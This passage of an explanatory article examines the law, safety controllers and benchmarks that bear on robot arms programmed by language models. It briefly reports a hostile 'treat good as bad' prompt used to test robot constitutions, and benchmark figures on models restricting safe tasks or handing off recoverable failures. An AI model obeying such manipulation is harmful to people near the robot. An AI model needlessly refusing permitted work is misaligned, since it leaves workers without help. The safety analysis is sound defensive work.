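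A vendor could easily describe a language model that writes robot programs as all three. The second half of the definition might still cover it, since a model that picks a dangerous speed can endanger the worker if nothing else limits the arm. But a safety component is high-risk under these rules only if the product also requires third-party assessment, and most robot applications don't. A model that writes task programs will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk category, however much the worker relies on its choices.

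Under these rules, a model that the vendor presents as a convenience attracts few additional duties, while one made responsible for keeping the worker safe may need outside assessment and will probably have to meet the new requirements in 2028. The lighter treatment is sensible if a separate safety function limits the arm, but it also gives vendors a questionable incentive not to mention safety.

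The AI Act still gives the worker's employer one modest duty. Companies that use AI systems must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them, taking into account what the staff know and the setting in which they use the systems. The amended text doesn't require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy. An employer could reasonably start by teaching the worker that the model may set a speed she never mentioned.

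### Compensation after an injury

The Machinery Regulation governs what companies must do before and while they supply a machine. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

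The new directive treats software as a product, so the company that supplies the programming software, and possibly the developer of the language model inside it, can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. ISO 10218, by contrast, has no role for a model developer. An injured worker doesn't need to prove negligence, but she normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. Courts may presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

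A court deciding whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. A vendor can easily foresee that people with no robotics training will leave out a speed or force, especially if it has advertised the robot to them. It would struggle to argue that a worker caused the defect by saying "quickly" instead of giving a speed.

The directive also treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets a threshold for "substantial" modification, the directive uses it, so the Machinery Regulation's definition matters here too. The wording fits a company that refits and resells robots better than an employer that modifies its own robot arm and keeps using it.

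### Employers' duties in the United States and the United Kingdom

An employer has safety duties whether or not it also becomes a manufacturer. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard for industrial robots, so it relies on this general duty and on broader rules, such as those on machine guarding. The Robotic Industries Association notes that industry standards are voluntary. They can still help show that an industry recognized a hazard, so an employer that ignores R15.06 takes a risk.

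The general duty doesn't depend on who wrote the program, so an employer who lets untrained workers give a robot new tasks remains responsible for the hazards those tasks create. This is consistent with OSHA's expectation that employers who integrate their own robots meet the integrator's requirements.

British law is more explicit about change. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, an employer must assess the risks and review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid or if the matters it covers have changed significantly. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require equipment to be suitable for the work and its users to be adequately trained.

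The bracket request falls under these rules more easily than under the EU's definition of a substantial modification. Switching from foam blocks to metal brackets may not require a new guard, but it gives an employer good reason to doubt an assessment that assumed foam. EU countries place comparable duties on employers through separate workplace safety laws, so employers there can't ignore the switch either.

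Some EU product rules still apply in the UK. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) places the July 2026 amendments within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol. A company that supplies robots in both Belfast and Birmingham therefore has to check two sets of product rules.

The worker has a legal duty of her own in Britain, where the 1974 Act requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and of others their work may affect. She would probably breach it if she sent the arm through a space where she could see a colleague standing. It is much harder to argue that reasonable care includes knowing how fast an arm may move towards a hand, particularly if her employer told her she needed no training.

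## Limits built into the robot's safety controller

An integrator can't inspect programs that workers haven't requested yet, but can set limits in the safety controller that no program can change. The controller enforces these limits through safety functions. Each function monitors one aspect of the arm's behaviour, such as tool speed, and slows or stops the arm before it exceeds the limit.

### Why safety functions run separately

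A speed limit kept in the safety controller stays in place when a language model rewrites the task program, which may happen many times a day. If the limit were a line in the program, the next rewrite could delete it. Keeping the limits in the controller also lets the manufacturer test the safety functions once, before the arm ships, instead of testing every program.

The safety functions also have to keep working when parts of the controller fail. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety of machine controls, grades them from performance level (PL) a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the arm would keep moving when the function should have stopped it. PL b requires fewer than ten such failures per million hours of operation, and PL d fewer than one.

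In a single-channel design, the failure of one sensor or processor can disable the protection. A Category 3 design tolerates any single fault, usually because two channels check each other. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the company's safety functions are PL d and Category 3, with a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 per ten million hours for each function, or one failure in more than 600 years of continuous running. If the safety controller detects a fault or an exceeded limit, it stops the arm and cuts power to the motors. However, a PL d function enforces a badly chosen speed limit just as reliably as a well-chosen one.

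Nelson Shea says that Part 1 of ISO 10218 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close. For the finished application, Part 2 suggests a default performance level (PL) for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives examples, including PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer can choose another level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

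### Class I and Class II robots

The 2011 edition required PL d for every industrial robot, whatever its size. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions and describes how the newer one divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less and a maximum force of 50 N or less. Its safety functions need only PL b. Every other robot is Class II and normally needs PL d.

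A robot's class depends on what the arm can physically do. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) stress in *New standards for industrial robots* that safety settings don't affect the class. The UR7e weighs 20.7 kg and can move its tool at about 4 m/s (Universal Robots, *UR7e User Manual*, 2026), so it remains Class II even if an integrator limits its speed to 250 mm/s.

A Class I robot is attractive for untrained users because nobody can raise its speed by changing a setting. But its safety functions may fail more often, and its force limit protects the worker less than it appears to. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N on the smallest contact area in the standard's test, 0.5 cm², produces 100 N/cm², which is below the Mainz pain limits for every part of the body. But it is above the 70 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske propose for clamping at the breastbone, and two and a half times their figure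 for the abdominal muscle. If their measurements are right, a Class I robot can still hurt someone it traps.

The weaker electronics also restrict what an integrator can build. Ferraro and colleagues show that if stopping the application depends on a PL b function in the robot and a PL c function in the gripper, the combination reaches PL b at best. To use a riskier tool, the integrator would have to improve the robot's own safety functions or add separate protection.

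### The settings on one make of robot

This table lists limits that an integrator can set on Universal Robots' arms. The purposes come from Universal Robots, and the examples apply them to the worker's bench.

| Setting | What it limits | Possible use at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How hard the tool or elbow presses on something it has trapped | Protecting a hand pinned against the bench |
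| Momentum | The moving mass multiplied by its speed | Softening a bump in open space |
| Speed | How fast the tool and elbow travel | Capping the speed of the handover |
| Position | Which planes in space the tool and elbow may not cross | Keeping the arm below her shoulders |
| Tool orientation | How far the tool may tilt from a chosen direction | Keeping a sharp end turned towards the robot |
| Stopping time | How long the arm takes to halt | Keeping a scanner's protective distance valid |
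| Stopping distance | How far the arm travels while halting | Leaving a gap in front of a shelf |

The two stopping limits are particularly useful for generated programs. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* gives the example of a 300-millisecond stopping time. With that limit set, the arm never moves too fast to stop within 300 milliseconds, whatever speed the program commands. An integrator can therefore calculate a scanner's protective distance once and rely on it for programs written later.

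The safety controller has no setting for pressure, although the standard limits both pressure and force. A force limit of 140 N suits a trapped hand if the gripper is blunt. If an edge with an area of 0.5 cm² presses on the hand, the strictest pressure limit for the hand allows only 95 N. The integrator has to calculate this force and enter it as the limit.

Each limit can have two values, one for normal operation and a lower one that applies in certain places or on a signal. An integrator could draw a plane above the bin and allow only 140 mm/s below it. This would keep the robot from making the descent in line 4 of the invented bracket program at 0.2 m/s, which is too fast for a trapped hand. The switch to the lower values is slower when it depends on an outside signal, such as one from a scanner. It can take up to 500 milliseconds, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm in that time.

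Anyone can read all these values on the screen, but changing them requires a password, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*. The company warns that failing to set a password can lead to injury or death, and wants access restricted to people who understand what a change does. The same manual page prints the factory default password, so unless someone replaces it, it stops only accidental changes.

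The controller also computes a checksum, a short code that changes whenever a setting does. A supervisor who has noted the code from the risk assessment can compare it with the one on the screen. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires such checks, as well as user authentication where a cyber threat assessment shows it is necessary. Both matter more when the software writing the programs is connected to the robot over a network. An employer should at least keep the password out of any file or prompt that the language model can read.

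### When the program asks for too much speed

Suppose the integrator has limited the tool to 250 mm/s, but line 7 of the bracket program sets a speed of 1.0 m/s. On a Universal Robots arm, the ordinary controller will normally slow the movement before the safety controller intervenes. It keeps to internal limits somewhat below the configured ones, and Universal Robots' *Safety Tolerances* (2022) describes this margin as a "cushion" that prevents needless stops. If the arm still exceeds the configured limit, the safety controller stops it.

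The safety margin keeps the arm slower than the limit the user sets. In *Setting safety speed*, a thread on the company's user forum, the owner of an older UR10 set a limit of 350 mm/s and found that the arm never exceeded 200 mm/s, because the robot was subtracting a margin of 150 mm/s. With a limit of 250 mm/s, it would have moved at 100 mm/s, and a one-metre handover would have taken ten seconds. The company's current table lists a speed tolerance of 50 mm/s. If the controller subtracts that amount from a 250 mm/s limit, the worker's handover takes five seconds instead of the one second programmed.

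Other robots stop instead. *Safety Monitoring Functions*, from a Mitsubishi robot manual, describes an arm that multiplies the programmed speed by a preset percentage and halts with an error if the result is still over the limit. With a setting of 20% and a limit of 250 mm/s, the arm would run at 200 mm/s when asked for 1.0 m/s, but a request for 1.5 m/s would come to 300 mm/s and stop it.

If the controller slows the robot down, the brackets still get delivered, but nobody may notice that the model set an unacceptable speed. If the controller stops the robot, the conflict is visible, but the robot looks broken to the worker. A model that writes its program in fragments could also try lower speeds until the controller accepts one. That would be harmless if the limit were right for the brackets, but the attempts would show only the highest speed the configuration permits.

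Several of the model's choices never meet a limit at all:

| In the bracket program | Does the safety configuration limit it? |
|---|---|
| Travel at 0.8 m/s and handover at 1.0 m/s | Yes, if the speed limit is lower |
| Descent into the bin at 0.2 m/s | Only if the limit near the bin is below 0.2 m/s |
| Position of the handover point | Only if a safety plane cuts it off |
| Grip force of 40 N | No |
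| Opening the gripper after one second | No |

The safety controller's limits don't cover the last two because the gripper is a separate device. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system does not protect the end-effector or monitor how it functions. The robot may therefore move the bracket at a safe speed and still drop it.

### Who chose the numbers

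Factory defaults vary widely. ABB's *Product manual* for its CRB 1300 arm gives a default speed limit of 250 mm/s, which the integrator can change after assessing the final application. Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters* lists defaults of 1,500 mm/s for speed and 150 N for force.

| | ABB's default | Hyundai's default |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 mm/s | 1,500 mm/s |
| Time to cover one metre | 4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
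| Compared with the 0.57 m/s calculated for a blunt blow to the chest | Under half | More than double |

Hyundai's force setting is also above the 140 N that the standard allows on a trapped hand. Its default momentum limit of 50 kg·m/s wouldn't help, because the example arm would have a momentum of only 30 kg·m/s even if all 20 kg of it moved at 1.5 m/s. These defaults may be reasonable behind a fence or as a starting point for an expert, but they are a poor choice for a bench where nobody has done an assessment.

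A strict default is safer for untrained users because a worker will notice and complain if the limit makes the arm too slow, whereas the first sign of a limit set too high may be an injury. But slowness also creates pressure to raise the limit. The UR10 owner in the forum thread had signed a commitment to 250 mm/s before testing in a customer's car factory, and objected to giving up 60% of the robot's speed for safety. Another user replied that no standard requires 250 mm/s and that he should assess the risk and measure the collision forces. This is sound advice for an integrator, but the worker at the bench has neither the training nor the measuring device to follow it.

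Values chosen for one application can allow much higher speeds, but they fit only the tool, parts and layout that the integrator assessed. Suppose the integrator set the limit at 0.57 m/s for foam blocks. If the worker then asks the robot to handle brackets, the safety controller still enforces 0.57 m/s, although a narrow edge against her chest calls for 0.24 m/s. Universal Robots warns that settings other than those from the risk assessment can leave hazards in place. Here, a hazard remains even though the settings match the risk assessment, because the assessment covered foam blocks and not brackets.

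An integrator who expects brackets could set the speed limit to 0.24 m/s for every part. Each foam block would then take 4.2 seconds to travel a metre instead of 1.8. This is probably the right choice if workers can request any part in the room. Separate limits for each type of part would be better, but then something has to identify the part reliably before the arm moves.

### Building the distance rule into the motion

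Conventional speed and separation monitoring is also slow because it usually applies the 1.6 m/s walking speed even to someone who is sitting still. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with measurements of how the person is moving.

A control barrier function is a formula that assigns a number, *h*, to every situation. The number is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Parma and colleagues define it as

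h = d_min − C

Here, d_min is the smallest distance between person and robot that the controller predicts if the arm starts an emergency stop now, and C is a margin of 25 cm. The prediction allows 0.15 seconds for the robot to react, then braking at 2.5 m/s², and takes account of the person's speed and acceleration. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant, 9.65 per second in the experiments. When *h* is 10 cm, it may shrink by at most 97 cm per second. At 1 cm, it may shrink by about 10 cm per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows progressively as it nears the boundary, and the controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

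If the worker sits motionless 75 cm from the arm, the conventional rule limits the arm's approach to about 0.3 m/s, while the new rule allows 1.0 m/s with the same braking values.

Parma and colleagues tested two versions of a safety controller on a ceiling-mounted UR10e, with a camera tracking 18 points on a person's body and a radar sensor confirming the person's position. One version could leave its planned path freely to avoid the person. The other could slow down along the path and leave it only within set bounds. In simulation, both versions and a conventional controller repeated a pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, using the same recording of human movement.

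| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rule | 41 | 100% | Not measured, as it cannot leave the path |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm |
| Barrier function, held near the path | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm |

The version kept near its path completed 19 times as many laps as the conventional controller. The lap count may overstate the gain, because the average speed setting differed much less (81% of the planned speed against 15%). In tests on the real arm, staying near the path cut the average error by about half, from 2.3 to 1.1 cm, compared with 63% in simulation.

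Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but their measurements don't fully support that claim. In the real-world test, *h* was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, who had moved too suddenly for the arm to reverse in time. They suggest a larger margin, at some loss of speed.

The 75 cm example shows how this could happen. If the worker suddenly reaches forward at 1.6 m/s while the arm approaches at 1.0 m/s, her hand could meet the arm 0.3 seconds later, while it is still moving at about 0.6 m/s. The conventional assumption protects her when she reaches without warning, though it looks wasteful while she sits still.

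The computing also has to be reliable. The controller ran as Python software on a desktop computer, and Parma and colleagues don't report a performance level for it. The calculation missed its deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and the robot then repeated its previous command for two milliseconds. That lapse is minor, but a program crash or a camera losing sight of her hand would be more serious. A sensible arrangement would let software like this plan the motion while the certified safety controller still enforces its own limits.

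### What the safety controller cannot detect

All these limits concern where the arm is, how it moves and how hard it pushes. The safety controller treats a steak knife carried at 200 mm/s the same as a paper cup at the same speed, and a scalding cup the same as a cold one. If the model picks the wrong part from the bin, the arm can deliver it without approaching any limit.

Universal Robots' limits apply only at the elbow, the tool flange and up to two tool points that the integrator defines. Suppose the worker asks the robot to fetch a 30 cm rail, which sticks out sideways from the gripper. If the wrist turns at its top speed of 180 degrees per second, the tip of the rail moves at 0.94 m/s while the tool point hardly moves. A limit on the wrist joint's speed would prevent this, but only if the integrator had thought of long parts. The controller also measures positions and speeds relative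 to the robot's base, so if the arm rides on a cart, its speed limit doesn't account for the cart's speed.

Robot makers can reply that the safety controller was never meant to be the only protection. Universal Robots requires additional safeguarding where built-in functions can't reduce the risk enough, for instance with a hazardous tool, and Nelson Shea lists safety scanners and light curtains as alternatives to a fence. This reply is strong for many jobs, because a scanner that halts the arm whenever someone comes within reach protects that person equally well whether the arm is moving a knife or a sponge, and it doesn't need to identify which.

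It is weaker for the bracket request, because the worker has asked the arm to come to her. The integrator could have the arm put each bracket on a tray and withdraw before she takes it. This would add a few seconds per bracket but keep her away from the moving arm. The bracket would still be sharp when she picked it up, and it could still be the wrong one. Sensors can cover some of the remaining hazards. For example, a thermometer in the gripper can detect hot objects, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

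Researchers are trying to add the missing knowledge to the control software. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, point out that filters based on control barrier functions usually handle only geometric limits that someone has supplied in advance. Their system identifies the objects in camera images and asks a language model where the object in the gripper must not go relative to each of the others, whether to approach them with caution, and whether the arm may tilt the object it holds. For example, the arm must keep a cup of water upright and out of the space above a laptop, but it may carry a dry sponge over the laptop. The filter converts the answers into barrier functions and corrects any command that would violate these limits. The system worked on a real arm in a kitchen, both under remote control and with a learned controller.

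*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes a constraint worded as "avoid the" followed by the name of an obstacle. The filter measures the distance to that obstacle from the whole arm and anything the arm is holding, which would include the end of the rail. The tests so far have been in simulation, and someone still has to name the obstacle.

Both systems can enforce rules that depend on what an object is, but neither is independent in the way a safety controller is. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the forbidden zones depend on the camera software labelling each object correctly and on the language model recognising the danger. If the software labels a sharp bracket as a foam block, the filter will enforce the rules for foam.

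## Leaving the missing limits to the language model

A safety controller can't tell a sharp bracket from a foam block, but a language model often can. It receives the worker's words and may also receive camera images of her bench, and its training data include many descriptions of people being cut by knives and scalded by coffee. In principle, it could add the precautions she left out before it starts writing the program, such as turning the sharp edge away from her, slowing down near her hand, and keeping hold of the bracket until she has it.

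Nobody could write a complete list of such precautions in advance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove, not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and carrying a wine glass upright. An integrator can't configure a safety function that keeps peanuts from someone with an allergy. The model also works when the request is made, so it can take account of a part that arrived months after the risk assessment.

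People can still influence what the model does. A software developer can put rules in the prompt, an employer can supply a longer rulebook, and the model's developer can train it to be careful. An engineer can also have the model draft limits from a safety standard and then write them into ordinary code.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method is to add a rule such as "never exceed 250 mm/s near a person" to the hidden instructions sent to the model with every request. This takes a minute and needs no new hardware. But the rule only influences the program the model writes, and it can't slow the arm if the model sets a speed of 800 mm/s anyway.

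*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models break rules of this kind. The researchers showed models 164 pairs of images and rules about a robot's physical limits, and asked them to point to things the robot could safely handle. One rule allowed 10 kg per arm, required both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and ruled out heavier objects. A model failed if any of its points landed on a forbidden object. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2025 failed between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Rules about the gripper caused the most errors. In one example, the gripper was a simple clamp that would drop anything held off balance, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip the object.

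A speed cap should be easier to follow, because the model only has to write a small enough number and doesn't have to judge weight or balance from a picture. A cap that applies only "near a person" is harder, since the model also has to work out where the person is. The safety controller could enforce a cap without that condition more reliably than the model could.

### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that goes at the start of the prompt. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write most of theirs. They took frames from videos of homes and offices, used an image generator to add something dangerous, and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a rule that would prevent the harm. An image of a chainsaw on a table led to a rule against ever pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The model then looked for situations where a rule would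 give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover them.

Sermanet and colleagues see advantages in written rules over relying on a model's common sense. Different models can share the same rules, people can read and edit them, and a model can cite the rule behind a refusal. Small models, which robots often need for speed, may also lack the knowledge that the rules contain.

ASIMOV is a benchmark for testing the constitutions, built from edited images, US hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The model reads a situation and an instruction, then judges whether the instruction breaks the constitution or, if there is no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long since superseded.

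| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal score | Score when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution scored about four points higher than no constitution, and a text of 929 characters did slightly better. The four-point gain is uncertain because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question. The longest constitution helped mainly against a hostile prompt to treat good as bad. That matters if someone tries to manipulate the robot, but the worker asking for her brackets isn't trying to do that.

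The rules also don't specify numbers. One generated constitution sensibly tells the robot to "move slowly and predictably when working near humans", but the model still has to turn "slowly" into a speed, just as it had to with the worker's "quickly".

### Recognising a danger and choosing a limit

Models are good at recognising danger in a written description. Jindal and colleagues turned hospital reports into 319 short scenarios and asked models to pick the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%. The top score was only 74% when models had to judge how a proposed action would change the risk. When models watched videos instead of reading text, their accuracy at recognising risks was also lower, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models generally did worse.

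Recognising dangerous actions one at a time doesn't guarantee a safe plan. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave nine models complete written descriptions of household scenes, so poor vision couldn't explain any mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions when it judged each one separately. It then planned whole tasks, such as heating a slice of potato, in scenes with an average of 12 hazards, including metal cutlery left in the microwave. It completed 78.2% of these tasks safely, and none of the other eight models reached 65%.

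*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the bracket request, and it includes much newer models. The test gives a model an instruction with one image or a short sequence of images. The model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with explicit safety constraints. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failed attempt or hand over to a person. It then has to identify the danger, such as an exposed blade pointing at the person receiving it, propose a suitable next action, and list any necessary constraints. An answer passes only if every part is acceptable, though the list needs only half of the expected constraints.

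| Model | Passed, single images | Passed, sequences | Went ahead without a needed precaution, single images | Restricted a safe task, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 5.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% | 57.4% | 5.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
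| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |

These models seldom went ahead when the situation called for care, but they had much more trouble responding correctly. Based on the error rates that Cui and colleagues report for each stage, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 51% of the sequences where the right answer was to add constraints, GPT-6 Astra about 48%, and the older GPT-5.5 about 64%.

The pass mark is also low for a safety test. If the expected constraints for the brackets were "turn the edge away" and "wait until she is holding it", a model could pass by naming only one. The images came from a video generator. GPT-5 graded the answers, although it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time.

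None of these tests compares a model's chosen speed or force with the contact limits in the standards. The tests suggest that a current model would probably notice the bracket's edge, but they don't show whether it would then choose 0.24 m/s or 0.8 m/s.

### Training a model to be careful

Jindal and colleagues improved a Gemini robotics model with only 200 training examples. In each one, the written reasoning lists every object in the image and marks it as allowed or forbidden under the rule before giving the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for pointing to forbidden objects. The trained model broke fewer rules than any other they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. However, the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

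Training can also make a model too careful. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on about 40,000 examples of safe responses. Its pass rate rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. But the share of safe tasks it restricted in the sequences also rose, from 47.4% to 71.9%. It handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1% before training. A model like this would often interrupt the worker at her bench.

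### Seeing a collision coming

A model could also watch the arm through a camera and stop it in time. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested whether models can judge when a robot is about to hit something. In simulated homes, a mobile robot either follows a walking person or moves objects in a space it shares with a person. The model receives images from three moments. In one task, it has to decide whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it has to warn of a coming collision, 0.17 to 0.67 seconds ahead if the collision is with the person.

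Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The best result on either task was 56% on macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms and weights the three outcomes equally. A human expert reached 74% on the same clips. On average across test conditions, the models recognised 57% of imminent collisions with a person but only 39% of those already happening. They also raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, warned of a collision in 77% of near misses when given ordinary colour images from the robot's arm and the person's head.

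Depth images, which record how far away things are, didn't reliably improve the results. The models had no readings of the robot's own position or joints, which a real controller would have, so the test was harder than it needs to be for a monitoring system. The test also used a mobile robot rather than an arm at a bench. But similar failures appeared in real recordings, so the simulation is unlikely to explain them.

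Models can also misjudge timing. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment in a video when someone could still have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A robot arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 75 cm in that time.

Google has since released a successor to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it follows physical safety limits and detects nearby people better than version 1.6 and other leading models. The new model can stop a humanoid robot when someone approaches and resume work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These are the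 right abilities to test, but detecting a nearby person is easier than judging whether the robot is about to hit them.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Handing sharp metal parts to a person seems to fit that description, so an employer who relied on this model alone to protect the worker would be going against Google's terms.

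### Limits derived from a standard

A model can also help to set limits long before the robot moves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, prompted a language model to act as a senior safety expert and turn the requirements of ISO 13849-1 into a condition that software can check:

d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

Here, d(t) is the current distance between the person and the robot, and v_max is the highest speed at which they could approach each other. T_stop is the delay between capturing a camera image and sending the stop signal. The last term, d_offset, is a margin of one and a half times the arm's braking distance.

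The language model is not used once the robot is running. Fixed code on two identical, inexpensive processors detects people in the camera images, calculates their distance and stops the robot if anyone is too close. Each processor monitors the other. This avoids a major weakness of prompting, because the stopping condition stays the same from one request to the next and an engineer can review it beforehand.

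In hardware tests, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds over 10,000 cycles in three scenes and never exceeded 58. When the researchers simulated faults, the system detected a frozen AI chip in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in voltage in 38. Detecting a failed sensor took two seconds because they had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. If one processor had to restart, which took about 40 seconds, the other kept working. The researchers present the design as a route towards Category 3 and PL d but don't claim certification.

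They did not test whether the model had interpreted the standard correctly, although they say engineers should verify its output. This condition is doubtful because ISO 13849-1 deals with the reliability of safety controls, while the rule for separation distance is in Part 2 of ISO 10218. The table compares the two for the earlier example of an arm moving at 1.0 m/s while a person walks towards it.

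| Part of the distance | ISO 10218 | Condition from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| Person's travel while the arm brakes | 0.48 m | Not included |
| Arm's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.23 m, with the extra margin |
| Person's reach | 0.85 m | Not included |
| Measurement error | 0.10 m | Not included |
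| Total | 1.84 m | 0.49 m |

Someone who kept walking after crossing the 0.49 m boundary would meet the arm about 0.2 seconds later. The arm would still be moving at roughly 0.7 m/s, above the 0.57 m/s calculated for a blunt blow to the chest. The condition looks like a proper safety formula and includes a margin, so a reviewer who didn't know the ISO rule could easily approve it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also wanted their system to recognise out-of-place objects and dangerous behaviour, which a distance rule can't detect. The results were weaker. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1, the system averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and it scored 0.45 on one set of objects. They ran these tests on a workstation, not on the two small processors.

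### When the user feels confident

In *GPTAlly*, a language model changes a safety setting according to how the user feels. Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues argue that fixed settings ignore how safe people feel, and that an anxious person may hesitate or move erratically, making a collision more likely.

The user tells the robot, a Universal Robots UR5e arm, something like "I am not confident around robots." GPT-4 converts the remark into a factor between 0 and 2, which goes into a danger score:

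danger score = S(factor × f)

In this formula, f combines the arm's speed with its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, and S is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The robot stops if the score exceeds 0.8. A factor of 1 has no effect, while 1.5 makes the arm stop further from the person and 0.5 lets it come closer before stopping.

At a factor of 0, speed and distance drop out of the formula, so the score stays the same however fast the arm moves and however close it gets, until it touches the person. Bastin and colleagues reserve this value for users confident enough to "drastically reduce the safety evaluation". The arm's own safety controller would still enforce its limits, but the distance at which the robot stops would no longer protect anyone.

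In a test of the factor, 32 people and GPT-4 each chose a value for each of 12 remarks. GPT-4's choices followed a similar pattern to the people's average. It even chose a higher factor, which makes the robot more careful, for a heartbroken user. The participants filled in online forms, and one person performed all the physical demonstrations. The results suggest that GPT-4 can estimate how safe someone feels, but not that a robot set this way is safe for that person.

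In another test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a stopped arm should wait, withdraw or choose a different target, following rules the user stated in ordinary language. It averaged about 80% accuracy, with a few results below 50%. Bastin and colleagues conclude that the system is better suited to situations where errors have minimal consequences.

A model should not loosen a safety limit because the user feels confident. Confidence doesn't change how much force a worker's hand can withstand, so the clamping limit is 140 N for confident and nervous workers alike. The consequences of a mistake are also very unequal. If the model wrongly classifies a worker as afraid, she waits a few extra seconds, but if the speech recognition misses the "not" in "I am not confident", the arm comes closer to someone who has just asked it to be careful.

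Some remarks are about facts rather than feelings. "There's nobody near the arm" would justify a higher speed if true, but a scanner can check this and will also detect a visitor who walks in a minute later.

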